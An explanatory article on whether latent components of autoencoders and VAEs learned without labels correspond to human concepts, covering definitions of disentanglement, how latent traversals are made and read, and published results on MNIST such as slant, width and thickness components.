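# Do autoencoder components learned without labels match human concepts, and how can it be checked?

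## What would it mean for a latent component to match a human concept?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt images as close as possible to the originals, for example by reducing the squared difference between corresponding pixels. It uses no labels for what the images show. A small image of a handwritten digit may have 784 pixels and a code of only ten numbers. The network can't copy every pixel into so short a code, so the code has to hold whatever is most useful for telling one image from another.

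Each number in the code is a latent component, also called a latent dimension. A component matches a human concept if raising it changes the decoded image in a way that people have a word for, such as making a digit lean further to the right or thickening its strokes. Training a plain autoencoder does not require such a match. The decoder receives the whole code at once, so mixing the numbers together does not make reconstruction worse as long as the decoder can undo the mixing.

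### The variational autoencoder

Much of the research on this question uses the variational autoencoder (VAE). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) replaced the single code for each image with a probability distribution over codes. Given an image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component. These define a Gaussian distribution over plausible codes z for that image, called the posterior q(z|x). The decoder takes a code sampled randomly from this posterior. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution that specifies where codes should lie before any image is seen. It is usually a Gaussian with independent components, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

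Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over all the images:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The left-hand part is the reconstruction term. In it, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image x given the code z, and E is the average over draws of z from the posterior. The term is high when codes throughout the posterior decode to something close to x. The part after the minus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the posterior differs from the prior and is zero only when the two are identical. With Gaussians, it is a sum over components, each contributing ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

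A component with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image is inactive. It incurs no penalty, and it conveys nothing about the image because its distribution is always the same. A component that places an image precisely, at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, incurs a penalty of about 3.8 units. Training preserves that precision only if it improves the reconstruction term by at least as much.

Averaging the posteriors of all the images gives the aggregate posterior, which Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, describe as the distribution of codes for the entire dataset. For 60,000 digit images, it is the average of 60,000 narrow distributions. The penalty pulls the codes toward the prior but always competes with reconstruction, so the aggregate posterior can differ from the prior. Any claim that components are independent across a dataset is a claim about the aggregate posterior.

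### Factors of variation and disentanglement

A factor of variation is a property that differs across a collection of images, such as slant, width or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe the usual assumption that values are first drawn for a small number of meaningful factors and an image is then produced from them. An ideal encoder would recover those values from the image. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued for separating, or disentangling, as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. They explained that this is hard because light, shape and material interact in a photograph, and a shadow can be mistaken for the edge of an object.

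Kim and Mnih take their definition from that review. A code is disentangled when changing one component changes one factor and leaves the others nearly fixed. It is entangled when one component changes several factors, or when one factor is spread over several components. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a VAE with a heavier divergence penalty, gives an example of entanglement. In an ordinary VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, the component that turned the head also altered the person's expression, glasses and apparent gender.

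This definition is usable, but *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that there is still no widely agreed one. The paper separates three requirements that earlier work had proposed under varying names. Modularity means each component captures at most one factor. Compactness means a single component captures each factor. Explicitness means the code as a whole retains the relevant information about the factors. If two components both change slant and nothing else, the code is modular but not compact. If one component changes both slant and width, and no other component changes either, the code is compact but not modular.

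The result can also depend on whether one tests the encoder or the decoder. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) uses a definition that tests the encoder: a component passes if, once some factor is fixed, changing the other factors does not change the component. In the common visual check, the latent traversal, one changes a component and looks at the decoded images, which tests the decoder. The two tests can disagree even when the autoencoder is perfect. Suppose the first component equals slant, and the second equals slant plus thickness. The first component responds only to slant, so it passes the encoder test. But if one raises it while holding the second fixed, thickness has to fall to keep the sum constant. The decoded digits lean further and get thinner, so a viewer would correctly conclude that the component changes both slant and thickness in the decoded images.

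Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, instead start from transformations of the world that change one property and leave the rest unchanged. For example, an object on a grid can move sideways, move up and down, or change colour. A representation of this world is disentangled if it divides into parts, each of which changes under only one of these transformations. A part may contain several components, so colour stored as amounts of red, green and blue would qualify even though no single component corresponds to "colour". Rotations of a solid object about three axes must share one part rather than have one each, because turning the object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also characterises factors by how they act on the observed data instead of by their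 statistical independence, which suggests that the definition is still being worked out.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that a component "has learned slant" is usually making four claims: that the component carries information, that it varies independently of the others, that it controls one factor, and that people recognise this factor and give it the same name. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, distinguish informativeness, separability and interpretability. People's judgement should be a fourth criterion.

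A component carries information if its value narrows down which image the encoder received. Do and Tran measure this as the mutual information between component and image, which is zero for an inactive component. Informative components are not necessarily independent of each other. For example, two components might both rise as the strokes of a digit thicken. Both would be informative, but each could largely be predicted from the other.

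Components are independent if, across the dataset, knowing the value of one does not help predict the values of the rest. Researchers measure departures from independence with the total correlation, which is zero when all the components are independent. Kim and Mnih point out that a model can reach zero without encoding anything about the images, by making every posterior equal to the prior.

It does not guarantee control of a single factor either. Let slant s and thickness t vary independently over a set of digits, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and define two components, a = (s + t)/√2 and b = (s − t)/√2. Both are standard Gaussians, and they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance. The decoder can recover slant and thickness exactly from a and b, so reconstruction does not suffer, and the aggregate posterior can match the prior as well as before.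 Yet raising a while holding b fixed makes the digit both more slanted and thicker.

This example rotates the code by 45 degrees. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) makes the same point with a rotation in three dimensions, which leaves reconstruction as good as before but makes the individual components lose their meaning. The 2017 β-VAE paper also states that classical methods such as principal component analysis can produce independent components that don't align with the factors that generated the data. Even so, researchers often treat independent components as the true factors. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that much earlier work assumed, openly or tacitly, that disentanglement meant capturing the true factors, which in synthetic data are independent by construction.

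Even if a component controls exactly one factor, people may not recognise that factor. For example, a component could alter only how sharply the lower half of a digit curves relative to the upper half. Measurements could confirm this, but an ordinary viewer might see only that the digits look slightly different and have no name for the difference. Do and Tran's criterion for interpretability does not cover this case, because it only tests whether a component and a concept from a predefined list determine each other. Only tests with viewers can show whether they would arrive at the concept unprompted.

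Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared disentanglement scores with human understanding. In one study, people moved sliders that controlled the components of digit models and wrote down what each slider did. For one component of a VAE variant trained with extra pressure to make its components independent, they wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". For a component that a different model had learned with the help of digit labels, they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". The first set is hard to interpret. "Closedness" and "0-1" may describe the same change, since a 0 is a closed loop and a 1 has none, but "thickness" describes a different one. Ross and colleagues suspected that the model had mixed style with digit identity. One participant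 using the same model raised another possibility, that viewers can understand a change even though "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

### Two image sets

The digits in that study come from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten numerals. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, supplies 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled with its digit. According to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, each digit was scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, and centred in a grey-level image of 28 by 28. This removes most of the variation in position and overall size, so the images differ mainly in which digit they show and how the writer formed it. The dataset doesn't record the slant or stroke thickness of any image, so a researcher who believes that a component tracks slant has no slant labels to compare it with.

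dSprites is the opposite sort of collection. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, generated black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels by computer, as what they call a unit test for disentanglement. Their list has six factors, but colour is always white, so five vary: shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale (6 values), orientation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Kim and Mnih use the same data under the name 2D Shapes.

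Since the generating program recorded every factor, anyone can calculate how closely a component follows orientation or scale. The factors are also exactly independent because the grid is complete, so a shape's size doesn't help predict its position. Factors in real data are rarely independent. Do and Tran mention that beards and short hair tend to occur together in photographs of men, and Kim and Mnih concede that their own definition is simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated factors or hierarchies among them. dSprites is therefore about the easiest case available, and handwriting is harder both to disentangle and to score.

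### The hope, and the cost of a wrong reading

Learning without labels is attractive because it might find useful concepts without anyone having to label them. Bengio and colleagues expected progress to come from vast amounts of unlabelled data. Kim and Mnih give three reasons for learning without labels: humans manage it, labelling is expensive, and human labels may be inconsistent or may omit factors that people find difficult to identify. Discovering such a factor is valuable to a scientist, but it conflicts with the goal of matching human concepts, because viewers are least likely to share a name for a factor they struggle to identify.

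Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that they could not reliably identify the well-disentangled ones without labels. If that holds generally, a model trained on unlabelled data may learn a well-disentangled code, but its users may be unable to tell without labels.

This matters to anyone who relies on the code. Ross and colleagues have in mind scientists and doctors with large amounts of unlabelled data, who would need to understand the components to learn anything from them. Suppose a clinic follows patients' handwriting over time and assumes that component a from the example above measures slant. A patient switches to a broader pen, so stroke thickness rises by two standard deviations while slant stays the same. Component a rises by 2/√2, or about 1.4, and the clinic wrongly records a marked change in slant. The clinic could not detect the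 error from the reconstructions, because the rotated code rebuilds each page as accurately as the unrotated one.

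## How is a latent traversal made and read?

A latent traversal would expose the clinic's mistake. It is a row of images decoded from one image's code as a single component steps through a series of values and the others stay fixed. If the clinic made a traversal for component a, the digits would lean further and further, but their strokes would also thicken. A traversal requires a trained encoder and decoder and a single image, but no labels.

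### The procedure

1. Encode a reference image and take the posterior mean of each component as its code.
2. Pick one component and a grid of values for it.
3. Make one copy of the code for each grid value. In each copy, replace the chosen component with that value and leave the other components alone.
4. Decode the copies and put the images in a row.
5. Return to the original code and do the same for the next component.

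Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, worked this way with values from −3 to 3.

Suppose an encoder has three components and gives a handwritten 3 the posterior means (1.2, −0.5, 0) and standard deviations (0.1, 0.2, 1). With the grid −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 3, the decoder receives these codes:

| Component varied | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
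| First | (−3, −0.5, 0) | (−1.5, −0.5, 0) | (0, −0.5, 0) | (1.5, −0.5, 0) | (3, −0.5, 0) |
| Second | (1.2, −3, 0) | (1.2, −1.5, 0) | (1.2, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.5, 0) | (1.2, 3, 0) |
| Third | (1.2, −0.5, −3) | (1.2, −0.5, −1.5) | (1.2, −0.5, 0) | (1.2, −0.5, 1.5) | (1.2, −0.5, 3) |

The encoder runs once and the decoder fifteen times. Only the middle code in the bottom row is the reference image's own code. The values in the top row jump from 0 to 1.5, skipping the reference image's own value, so no image in that row is the plain reconstruction.

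Kim and Mnih print the original images and their reconstructions above the traversals, so viewers can compare the rows with them and notice factors that the code has lost. In one of their models of dSprites, three components captured horizontal position, vertical position and scale, but none captured orientation. Viewers can't see that loss directly in a traversal row, but they can detect it when a reconstruction points the wrong way.

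Practice varies on the reference code. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) describes drawing it at random from the posterior instead of taking the mean, which makes little difference to a component with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. *Feature Disentanglement of Robot Trajectories* (2021) uses no reference example. It sets all fifteen components to zero, then varies one of them over ten evenly spaced values from −3 to 3. The all-zero code is the centre of the prior, but it is not typical, because a random draw from a fifteen-component standard Gaussian lies about 3.8 units from it on average. It may therefore decode to something that resembles no particular example in the data.

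The choice of reference image matters because the decoder is nonlinear, so the same step can have different effects on different images. Kim and Mnih say that comparing algorithms reliably would require inspecting traversals for many reference images, many training runs with different random starts, and several points during training. They consider this too slow and subjective, but still find traversals useful for spotting when a model has failed to disentangle.

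### How far to move the component

There are four common ways to set the range. The table shows each one for the example's first component, which is informative, and its third, which is inactive. The assumed posterior means across the dataset run from −2.9 to 3.1 for the first component and from −0.05 to 0.05 for the third.

| Rule | First component | Third component |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
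| Posterior mean ± 3 | −1.8 to 4.2 | −3 to 3 |
| Posterior mean ± 3 posterior standard deviations | 0.9 to 1.5 | −3 to 3 |
| Lowest to highest posterior mean in the data | −2.9 to 3.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

The fixed range of −3 to 3 comes from the prior, since 99.7% of a standard Gaussian lies within it. *Boxhead* (2021) describes its range as three standard deviations of the prior on either side, which is the same range when the prior is a standard Gaussian.

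For the first component, three standard deviations of the posterior is only 0.3 in either direction. If the component's values follow a standard Gaussian across the dataset, the interval from 0.9 to 1.5 contains about 12% of them, so the row shows only a small part of what the component can do. A viewer could easily conclude from the five similar images that the component does nothing. This rule moves precisely encoded components the least and gives the widest range to the inactive component, which has no visible effect.

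Readers therefore need to know which standard deviation a caption refers to. *dpVAEs* (2019) shows traversals that move five standard deviations in either direction from a reconstructed face. For the example component, the range would be −3.8 to 6.2 if the unit is the standard deviation across the dataset, taken as 1, but only 0.7 to 1.7 if it is the standard deviation of the posterior.

In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) compared a fixed traversal range with two ranges centred on the posterior mean, one scaled by the posterior standard deviation and one of constant width. They found the centred ranges more effective at identifying informative components. They explain that a posterior mean can lie far from zero, and a fixed range may then miss the values where the posterior is concentrated.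 For example, if an image is encoded at 3.4, a grid from −2 to 2 does not reach the image's own code.

Lang and colleagues' settings suggest that the width of the range matters as much as its centre. On simulated tables of numbers, they varied each component by fifteen posterior standard deviations either way, which is ±1.5 for a component with a standard deviation of 0.1. They used the mean ± 5 for data on wine and football matches, and the mean ± 1 for photographs of celebrities. For MNIST, they used a fixed range of −2 to 2 instead. Centring the range on the mean can also produce codes on which the decoder has had almost no training. In the example, the first component reaches 4.2, a value that a standard Gaussian exceeds about once in 75,000 draws.

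Taking the range from the data avoids both problems, as long as the extremes are not outliers. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) varied one component of a model of lemon photographs from −3.75 to 3.64, the lowest and highest posterior means in the dataset. The lemons appeared closer or further away, so the component encoded zoom. Anyone repeating this should check whether the grid value replaces the image's own value or is added to it, because the caption describes replacement but the formula in the text adds the two. With the formula, a photograph whose own value is 2 could reach 5.64, well outside the range of the data.

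Ross and colleagues left out the extremes, running their traversals between a low band at the 1st to 5th percentiles and a high band at the 95th to 99th. In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, Vemishetty and Arora (2025) instead went past the extremes, using 1.5 times the minimum and maximum over a batch of 128 images. They gave up the fixed range of −3 to 3 because some of their components had standard deviations far below 1. But a narrow spread of posterior means can also be a sign that a component is inactive, and a range based on that spread will barely move it. The row would then look unchanged whether or not the decoder could respond to a larger move.

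A figure with five images can skip a brief change between two neighbouring grid values. Lang and colleagues warn that a coarse grid can hide changes, and they decoded up to 1,000 values per component for their calculations, though the rows they print have only six or seven images.

### Finding inactive components first

The encoder's outputs are enough to identify inactive components before decoding any images. The measure is each component's share of the divergence from the prior, averaged over many images. For the handwritten 3 in the example, the three components contribute about 2.5, 1.3 and 0. Averaging matters because a useful component may have a mean near zero for a single image.

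Lang and colleagues plotted the posteriors of a fifteen-component model for 1,000 MNIST images. Seven components had variances below 0.1 and an average divergence of about 8. The other eight had an average divergence of about 0.003. This gap is so wide that almost any threshold would separate the same two groups. Lang and colleagues expect the separation to be less distinct when training sets a large divergence target but enforces it only weakly.

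The number of active components is a property of the model, not of handwriting. Ngo, Laabid and colleagues (2022), in *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models*, found 25 active components in a 64-component VAE trained on MNIST. The number stayed at 25 for any code with more than 25 components, but it changed with the network architecture or the weight on the divergence penalty. In the same model, the decoder's weights for the inactive components had shrunk to nearly zero. This is expected, because an inactive component supplies only random noise during training, and a decoder that responded to it would reconstruct images less accurately.

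Burgess and colleagues, like Kim and Mnih, sort their rows by divergence, which puts the inactive components at the bottom. dpVAEs instead shows the five components with the largest standard deviation under the aggregate posterior. This ranking is less reliable because an inactive component's posteriors all equal the prior, which gives it a standard deviation of 1 and can place it alongside informative components. The standard deviation of the posterior means does distinguish inactive components from informative ones, since it is close to zero for an inactive component.

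### Reading the rows

If nothing changes along a row and the divergence is near zero, the component is inactive. If nothing changes but the divergence is large, the range may be too narrow, or the reference image may lack the feature that the component controls. For example, a component that controls the size of a loop might not visibly change an image of a 1. Many published figures omit unchanging rows, which makes the code look more fully used than it is. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025), which applies traversals to galaxy images, shows only the six most sensitive of ten components for each model.

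Researchers hope to see only one attribute change along a row. Vemishetty and Arora, who trained VAEs on white squares, circles and triangles on a black background, call a component completely disentangled when it produces such a row. One row is weak evidence of this because it tests only one setting of the other components. If a component slants a 7 without otherwise altering it, the viewer still has to check whether it does the same to a 2 and to a thick-stroked 7.

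If several attributes change together, the component is entangled in the decoder. The cause may lie in the training data. Müller and colleagues traversed a component of a model trained on chest X-rays, some from patients with COVID-19. Changing it moved the chest in the image nearer to or further from the scanner, and they note that the appearance of the lungs could change too. In the training data, patients with the disease tended to appear closer, so the two attributes were already correlated. The traversal was still useful because it revealed a difference in positioning that a diagnostic system might rely on.

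Changing one component sometimes turns the object into a different one. In a traversal that started from a 3, Lang and colleagues found one MNIST component that produced a 2, a 3 and an 8 at different values. The row for another component began with a slanted 1, which became a 3 whose slant and curvature then gradually changed. They call these patterns interpretable, and a viewer can describe them, but a component that changes both the digit and its slant is not disentangled. Anyone who saw only the 3s in that row might call the component "slant". Such a row may also include images that are not digits.

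Two rows may also show the same change. Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a single blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four components, while a VAE with a divergence penalty weighted 150 times as heavily used two. Vemishetty and Arora likewise warn that two components can each change only one attribute but both encode the same one. Viewers can notice this only by comparing rows, and even then they will not see what happens when both components change at once.

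### Exemplars and sliders

Exemplars are sets of images with low or high values of a component, and they can be real images from the dataset. Müller and colleagues propose checking the meaning inferred from a traversal against the images with the lowest and highest values of the component. Real images cannot contain decoder errors, but they differ in many ways, so a viewer has to work out which difference corresponds to the component.

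Real exemplars test the encoder, so they can disagree with a traversal, which tests the decoder. In the earlier code made of slant and slant plus thickness, the images with the highest values of the first component would be strongly slanted digits with both thick and thin strokes. This suggests that the component encodes slant alone, but its traversal also thins the strokes. Both displays are accurate, and their disagreement is evidence that the components interact.

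Ross and colleagues generated exemplars instead. They took codes from the dataset, set one component to a low, medium or high value, and decoded the results in groups of eight. The other components vary within each group, so viewers look for what the eight images share. This display can fail for cyclic properties such as rotation. A shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks much like an unrotated one, so the low and high groups are nearly indistinguishable. A traversal also shows the angles in between.

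Sliders let the viewer change the code and see how the decoded image changes. Unlike with a printed row, the viewer can try the same component from many starting codes, stop between grid values, and move a second component to see whether the effect of the first one changes. Ross and colleagues mostly set the limits of their sliders at the lowest and highest values in held-out data, and ran the decoder in the viewer's web browser. They note that sliders are less common than traversals because someone has to build the interface.

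## What do components learned from handwritten digits look like?

Researchers have published displays of this kind for MNIST since 2013. The best-known results had appeared by 2022, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the dataset, often in a side experiment. MNIST's labels identify only the digit, so descriptions such as "rotation" or "width" come from researchers looking at the images.

### A map with two components

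Kingma and Welling trained a VAE on MNIST with a code of only two components, so they could show the decoder's whole output as a flat map. Each position on the map holds the image that the decoder produces from one pair of values. A similar display for ten components, with only five values each, would need 5¹⁰ images, or almost ten million.

To space the map by probability, they took evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and converted each into the value below which that share of a standard Gaussian lies. For example, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28. Equal steps on the map therefore cover equal shares of the prior, and rare codes take up little room.

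Neighbouring images on Kingma and Welling's map look alike, and one digit gradually turns into another along its rows and columns. Neither of the map's two components has a simple name. Together they determine both which digit is drawn and how it is drawn, so neither can control slant alone. Kingma and Welling presented the map as a way to visualise the data and did not claim that its axes had a meaning.

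### InfoGAN and the attempts to repeat it

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) rather than an autoencoder. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, while another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The individual random numbers in an ordinary GAN need not mean anything. Chen and colleagues split them into unstructured noise and a short code, with a separate part of the code for the digit, and trained the generator so that a further network could recover the code from the image. They used no labels in training.

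For MNIST, the code consisted of one of ten equally likely categories and two continuous numbers between −1 and 1. The category holds ln 10, or about 2.30, nats of information, and the estimated information shared between the code's category and the image soon reached that maximum. This shows only that the category was easy to recover from the image, which could have been equally true if the categories were ten bands of slant. The categories largely corresponded to the ten digits. When Chen and colleagues assigned each category to a digit after training, the error rate was 5%. In an ordinary GAN with the same ten-way input, changing the category had no clear meaning.

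Chen and colleagues wrote that the two continuous codes would ideally represent a digit's angle and stroke thickness. The codes they obtained appeared to control rotation and width. As a digit turned or widened, the generator also adjusted its thickness and stroke style, which kept the images natural but meant that, by the strict definition, each code changed more than one factor. The researchers varied both codes from −2 to 2, and reported that the images still changed in a meaningful way even though half of that range was outside the values used in training.

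Kim and Mnih re-ran InfoGAN with the published settings and got less consistent results. In five runs picked at random, varying the continuous codes changed which digit appeared, and the ten categories did not separate the digits cleanly. Every run eventually broke down, with the discriminator classifying all images as real, so they took their results from well before that point. A more stable training method prevented the breakdown, but the results were still inconsistent.

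Varying only the noise while keeping the code fixed often changed the digit, so the noise, which was supposed to be meaningless, carried some information about the digit. Adding a third continuous code or reducing the number of categories to two moved more of this information into the continuous codes. Even with twenty categories, the continuous codes affected the digit.

But the match between categories and digits can be stable. Hinz and Wermter (2018), in *Inferencing Based on Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, kept InfoGAN's latent code but added a separate encoder. Their categories matched the digit in 96.61% of test images on average over ten runs, with a spread of 0.32 percentage points. They describe the continuous codes as stroke width and rotation, and illustrate each with the test images that had the lowest and highest values. They give no figure for how consistently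 the codes took on these roles.

### Autoencoders with a separate component for the digit

Dupont (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, trained an autoencoder called JointVAE with ten continuous components and one discrete component that chooses among ten categories. The discrete component matched the digit in 88.7% of test images. Varying the continuous components changed stroke thickness, angle and width. Dupont also trained VAEs with only continuous components, over a large range of settings, and none of them separated the factors of variation in MNIST.

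When the discrete and continuous components shared one allowance for divergence from the prior, training assigned all of it to the continuous ones. Dupont therefore gave each kind its own allowance and gradually raised both from 0 to 5 units, of which the discrete component could use at most 2.30. The digit appeared in the code first, followed by angle and width. Dupont's explanation is that knowing the digit reduces reconstruction error the most.

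The allowance may also explain why the list of style attributes is so short. If a component's codes follow a standard Gaussian across the dataset and each posterior has a standard deviation of 0.2, the component uses an average of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6 units. Five units are enough for three such components, and Dupont named three continuous attributes. A larger allowance might have produced more.

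Dupont chose ten categories because there are ten digits, so the design includes some human knowledge even though training used no labels. With fewer categories, the model tended to merge similar digits, such as 4 with 9 or 5 with 8. With more categories, it split digits by writing style, such as 2s with and without a curl at the bottom, or 7s with and without a middle stroke.

Dupont warned that the quality of disentanglement varies with the random starting point, and two other groups later measured how much. Jeong and Song (2019), in *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, compared JointVAE with their own CascadeVAE, whose encoder supplies only the continuous components. CascadeVAE chooses the category mainly by finding which one lets the decoder reconstruct the image best. Traversals of its continuous components changed the digits' angle, width,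 stroke and thickness. Choi, Hwang and Kang (2020), in *Discond-VAE*, ran JointVAE ten times alongside their own model. The table shows the percentage of images whose category matched the digit, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Tested by | Continuous components | Average match | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JointVAE | Dupont | 10 | 88.7 (single figure) | – |
| JointVAE | Jeong and Song | 10 | 68.6 (9.2) | 82.3 |
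| JointVAE | Jeong and Song | 4 | 78.3 (7.2) | 92.8 |
| JointVAE | Choi and colleagues | 10 | 68.6 (9.2) | 80.9 |
| JointVAE | Choi and colleagues | 4 | 70.8 (5.9) | 79.2 |
| CascadeVAE | Jeong and Song | 10 | 81.4 (9.5) | 97.3 |
| CascadeVAE | Jeong and Song | 4 | 84.2 (5.0) | 96.4 |
| Discond-VAE | Choi and colleagues | 8 shared, 2 class-specific | 75.5 (7.6) | 83.0 |

Dupont's 88.7% is higher than the best ten-component run that either group obtained, so it probably came from an unusually good run. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, so the match falls by about ten percentage points if two digits share a category. One would expect an average of 68.6% if about three digits had no category of their own. The percentages apply only to the discrete component, so a run could match every digit and still mix slant with thickness in its continuous components.

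### Components that mean something for one digit only

JointVAE treats the continuous components as independent of the digit. That is reasonable for slant, since a writer can slant any digit, but not for the bar through a 7. Choi and colleagues designed Discond-VAE to learn both kinds of attribute. Its "public" components play the same role for every digit, while its "private" components have a separate Gaussian distribution for each category, so the same private component can control one feature of a 2 and a different feature of a 7.

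In traversals, the public components changed the digits' angle, slant, thickness and width. One private component changed the ring at the bottom of a 2, and another changed the centre stroke of a 7. Each had only minor or irrelevant effects on the other digits.

These are the same features that JointVAE separated when Dupont allowed it more than ten categories. JointVAE put 2s with a curl and 2s without one in separate categories, whereas Discond-VAE varied the curl continuously. People could reasonably describe it either way. Both models found these features, which suggests they are prominent in the data, but the design of the latent code determined whether they appeared as categories or as a scale.

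Class-specific components are easy to misread in a traversal. Someone who starts from a 3 and varies the component that controls the ring of a 2 might name it after some minor change to the 3. An accurate name has to include the condition, such as "size of the ring, if the digit is a 2".

### What changes when the digit is supplied

Another way to keep the digit out of the continuous components is to tell the model which digit each image shows. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (Pastrana, 2022) tested this by comparing an ordinary VAE, a VAE with a heavier divergence penalty, and a VAE with both the heavier penalty and digit labels. All three had ten components and used simple networks like those of Kingma and Welling. For each traversal, Pastrana drew a code from an image's posterior and varied one component from −5 to 5 in ten steps. Fewer than one in a million draws from a standard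 Gaussian fall outside that range, so the images at either end come from codes that the decoder almost never received in training.

In an autoencoder trained without labels and with a penalty ten times the usual weight, at least four components had no visible effect. Varying the others tended to turn one digit into another without isolating any visual attribute. Changing the ninth component, for instance, turned an 8 into a 6 at −5 and into a 3 at 5. The heavier penalty also blurred the reconstructions, and at twenty times the usual weight the digits were unrecognisable.

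Pastrana then gave the digit label to both the encoder and the decoder, keeping the penalty at ten times its usual weight. Seven components now had no visible effect. The other three controlled line weight, tilt and width, and had the same effects when Pastrana repeated the traversals on other digits. This is a visual judgement, without scores or repeated runs, but the contrast with the model without labels is large.

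The penalty helps to explain the contrast. To specify one of ten equally common digits, the code has to carry about 2.30 units of information, and the average divergence can't be smaller than the information carried. At ten times the usual weight, encoding the digit adds at least 23 units to the training loss. Without labels, encoding it may still lower the total loss, because the decoder reconstructs the image badly without that information. When the decoder receives the label, storing the digit in the code would add the same penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training removes it and the remaining components describe only how the digit is drawn.

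Supplying the label also makes the decoder's task easier. Widening a 0 and widening a 4 change different pixels, so the decoder needs the digit's identity to apply "wider" correctly. If several continuous components together encode the digit, changing one of them can alter both the digit and its width. Jeong and Song cite earlier work in which supplying the digit labels greatly improved an autoencoder's continuous components. They suspect that encoding discrete factors, such as the digit, and continuous ones in a single vector is too hard for the encoder.

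Pastrana's labels contained no information about line weight, tilt or width, so the model learned those attributes without labels for them, although it had help separating them from the digit. The labels do not explain why tilt and width ended up in separate components, since a code that mixed the two could reconstruct the images equally well.

### Traversals from 2025 and 2026

Recent models show similarly mixed results. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) examined a sparse VAE, in which only a few components are active for any one image. Trained without labels, the model had one component for rotation and another that squashed digits vertically, but none for thickness. A version that used class information had a thickness component that worked across different digits. Another component may control thickness only for the 4 and the 9,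 which would place it between the public and private components of Discond-VAE.

Training settings can determine whether varying a component changes the digit or only its style. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) compares four MNIST models trained with different settings, varying each component from −2 to 2 while holding the others at zero. In one model, varying any component changed the digit. In another, it changed only details of style, and a third model produced blurred images. All four used the same disentangling strength, so that setting alone did not determine the outcome.

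In their 2026 experiments, Lang and colleagues used ten components, a penalty weight of 30 and a target divergence of 30 units, compared with the 5 units that Dupont allowed the continuous components. Their code had no discrete component, so any information about the digit had to go into the continuous ones. They repeated the training ten times.

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) tested an autoencoder with ten components and a training objective intended to recover the hidden variables behind mixed data. Only some components had a recognisable meaning, and changing a component sometimes distorted digits into shapes a person would not write. The suggested causes are an unsuitable network architecture and an objective that had not been adapted to images.

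Colour is much easier to separate. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) trained a VAE without labels on a coloured version of MNIST, with only twice the usual penalty. Changing one component altered the colour while largely preserving the digit's shape. This component also had the highest correlation with the class label, about 0.72. Colour predicts the digit in this dataset, so a component can predict the class well without controlling the shape. Anyone who relied on the correlation alone might have wrongly named this component "digit".

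### Which attributes recur

Slant is the component found most consistently, though researchers call it rotation, angle or tilt. These words can refer to different changes, since rotation turns the whole digit while slanting shifts its top sideways relative to its base. The two look almost identical on a 1, but Choi and colleagues list angle and slant as separate attributes. The models may therefore have learned related changes rather than the same one.

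Thickness and width also recur, but less reliably. Chen and colleagues interpreted one of InfoGAN's continuous codes as digit width, while Hinz and Wermter, using the same code design, found stroke width. When Dupont ran InfoGAN for comparison, it left width and stroke thickness entangled. If one code changes both, researchers could easily name it after whichever change they notice first. The preparation of MNIST may also favour width, because fitting every digit into the same square box leaves most with similar heights but different widths.

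Slant, thickness and width affect many pixels in every digit, so encoding them improves reconstruction across the whole dataset. However, they account for only a small part of what a less restricted code contains. Even if each of them had its own component, as did a few features of particular digits, most of the 25 active components in Ngo and colleagues' MNIST model would still have no published name.

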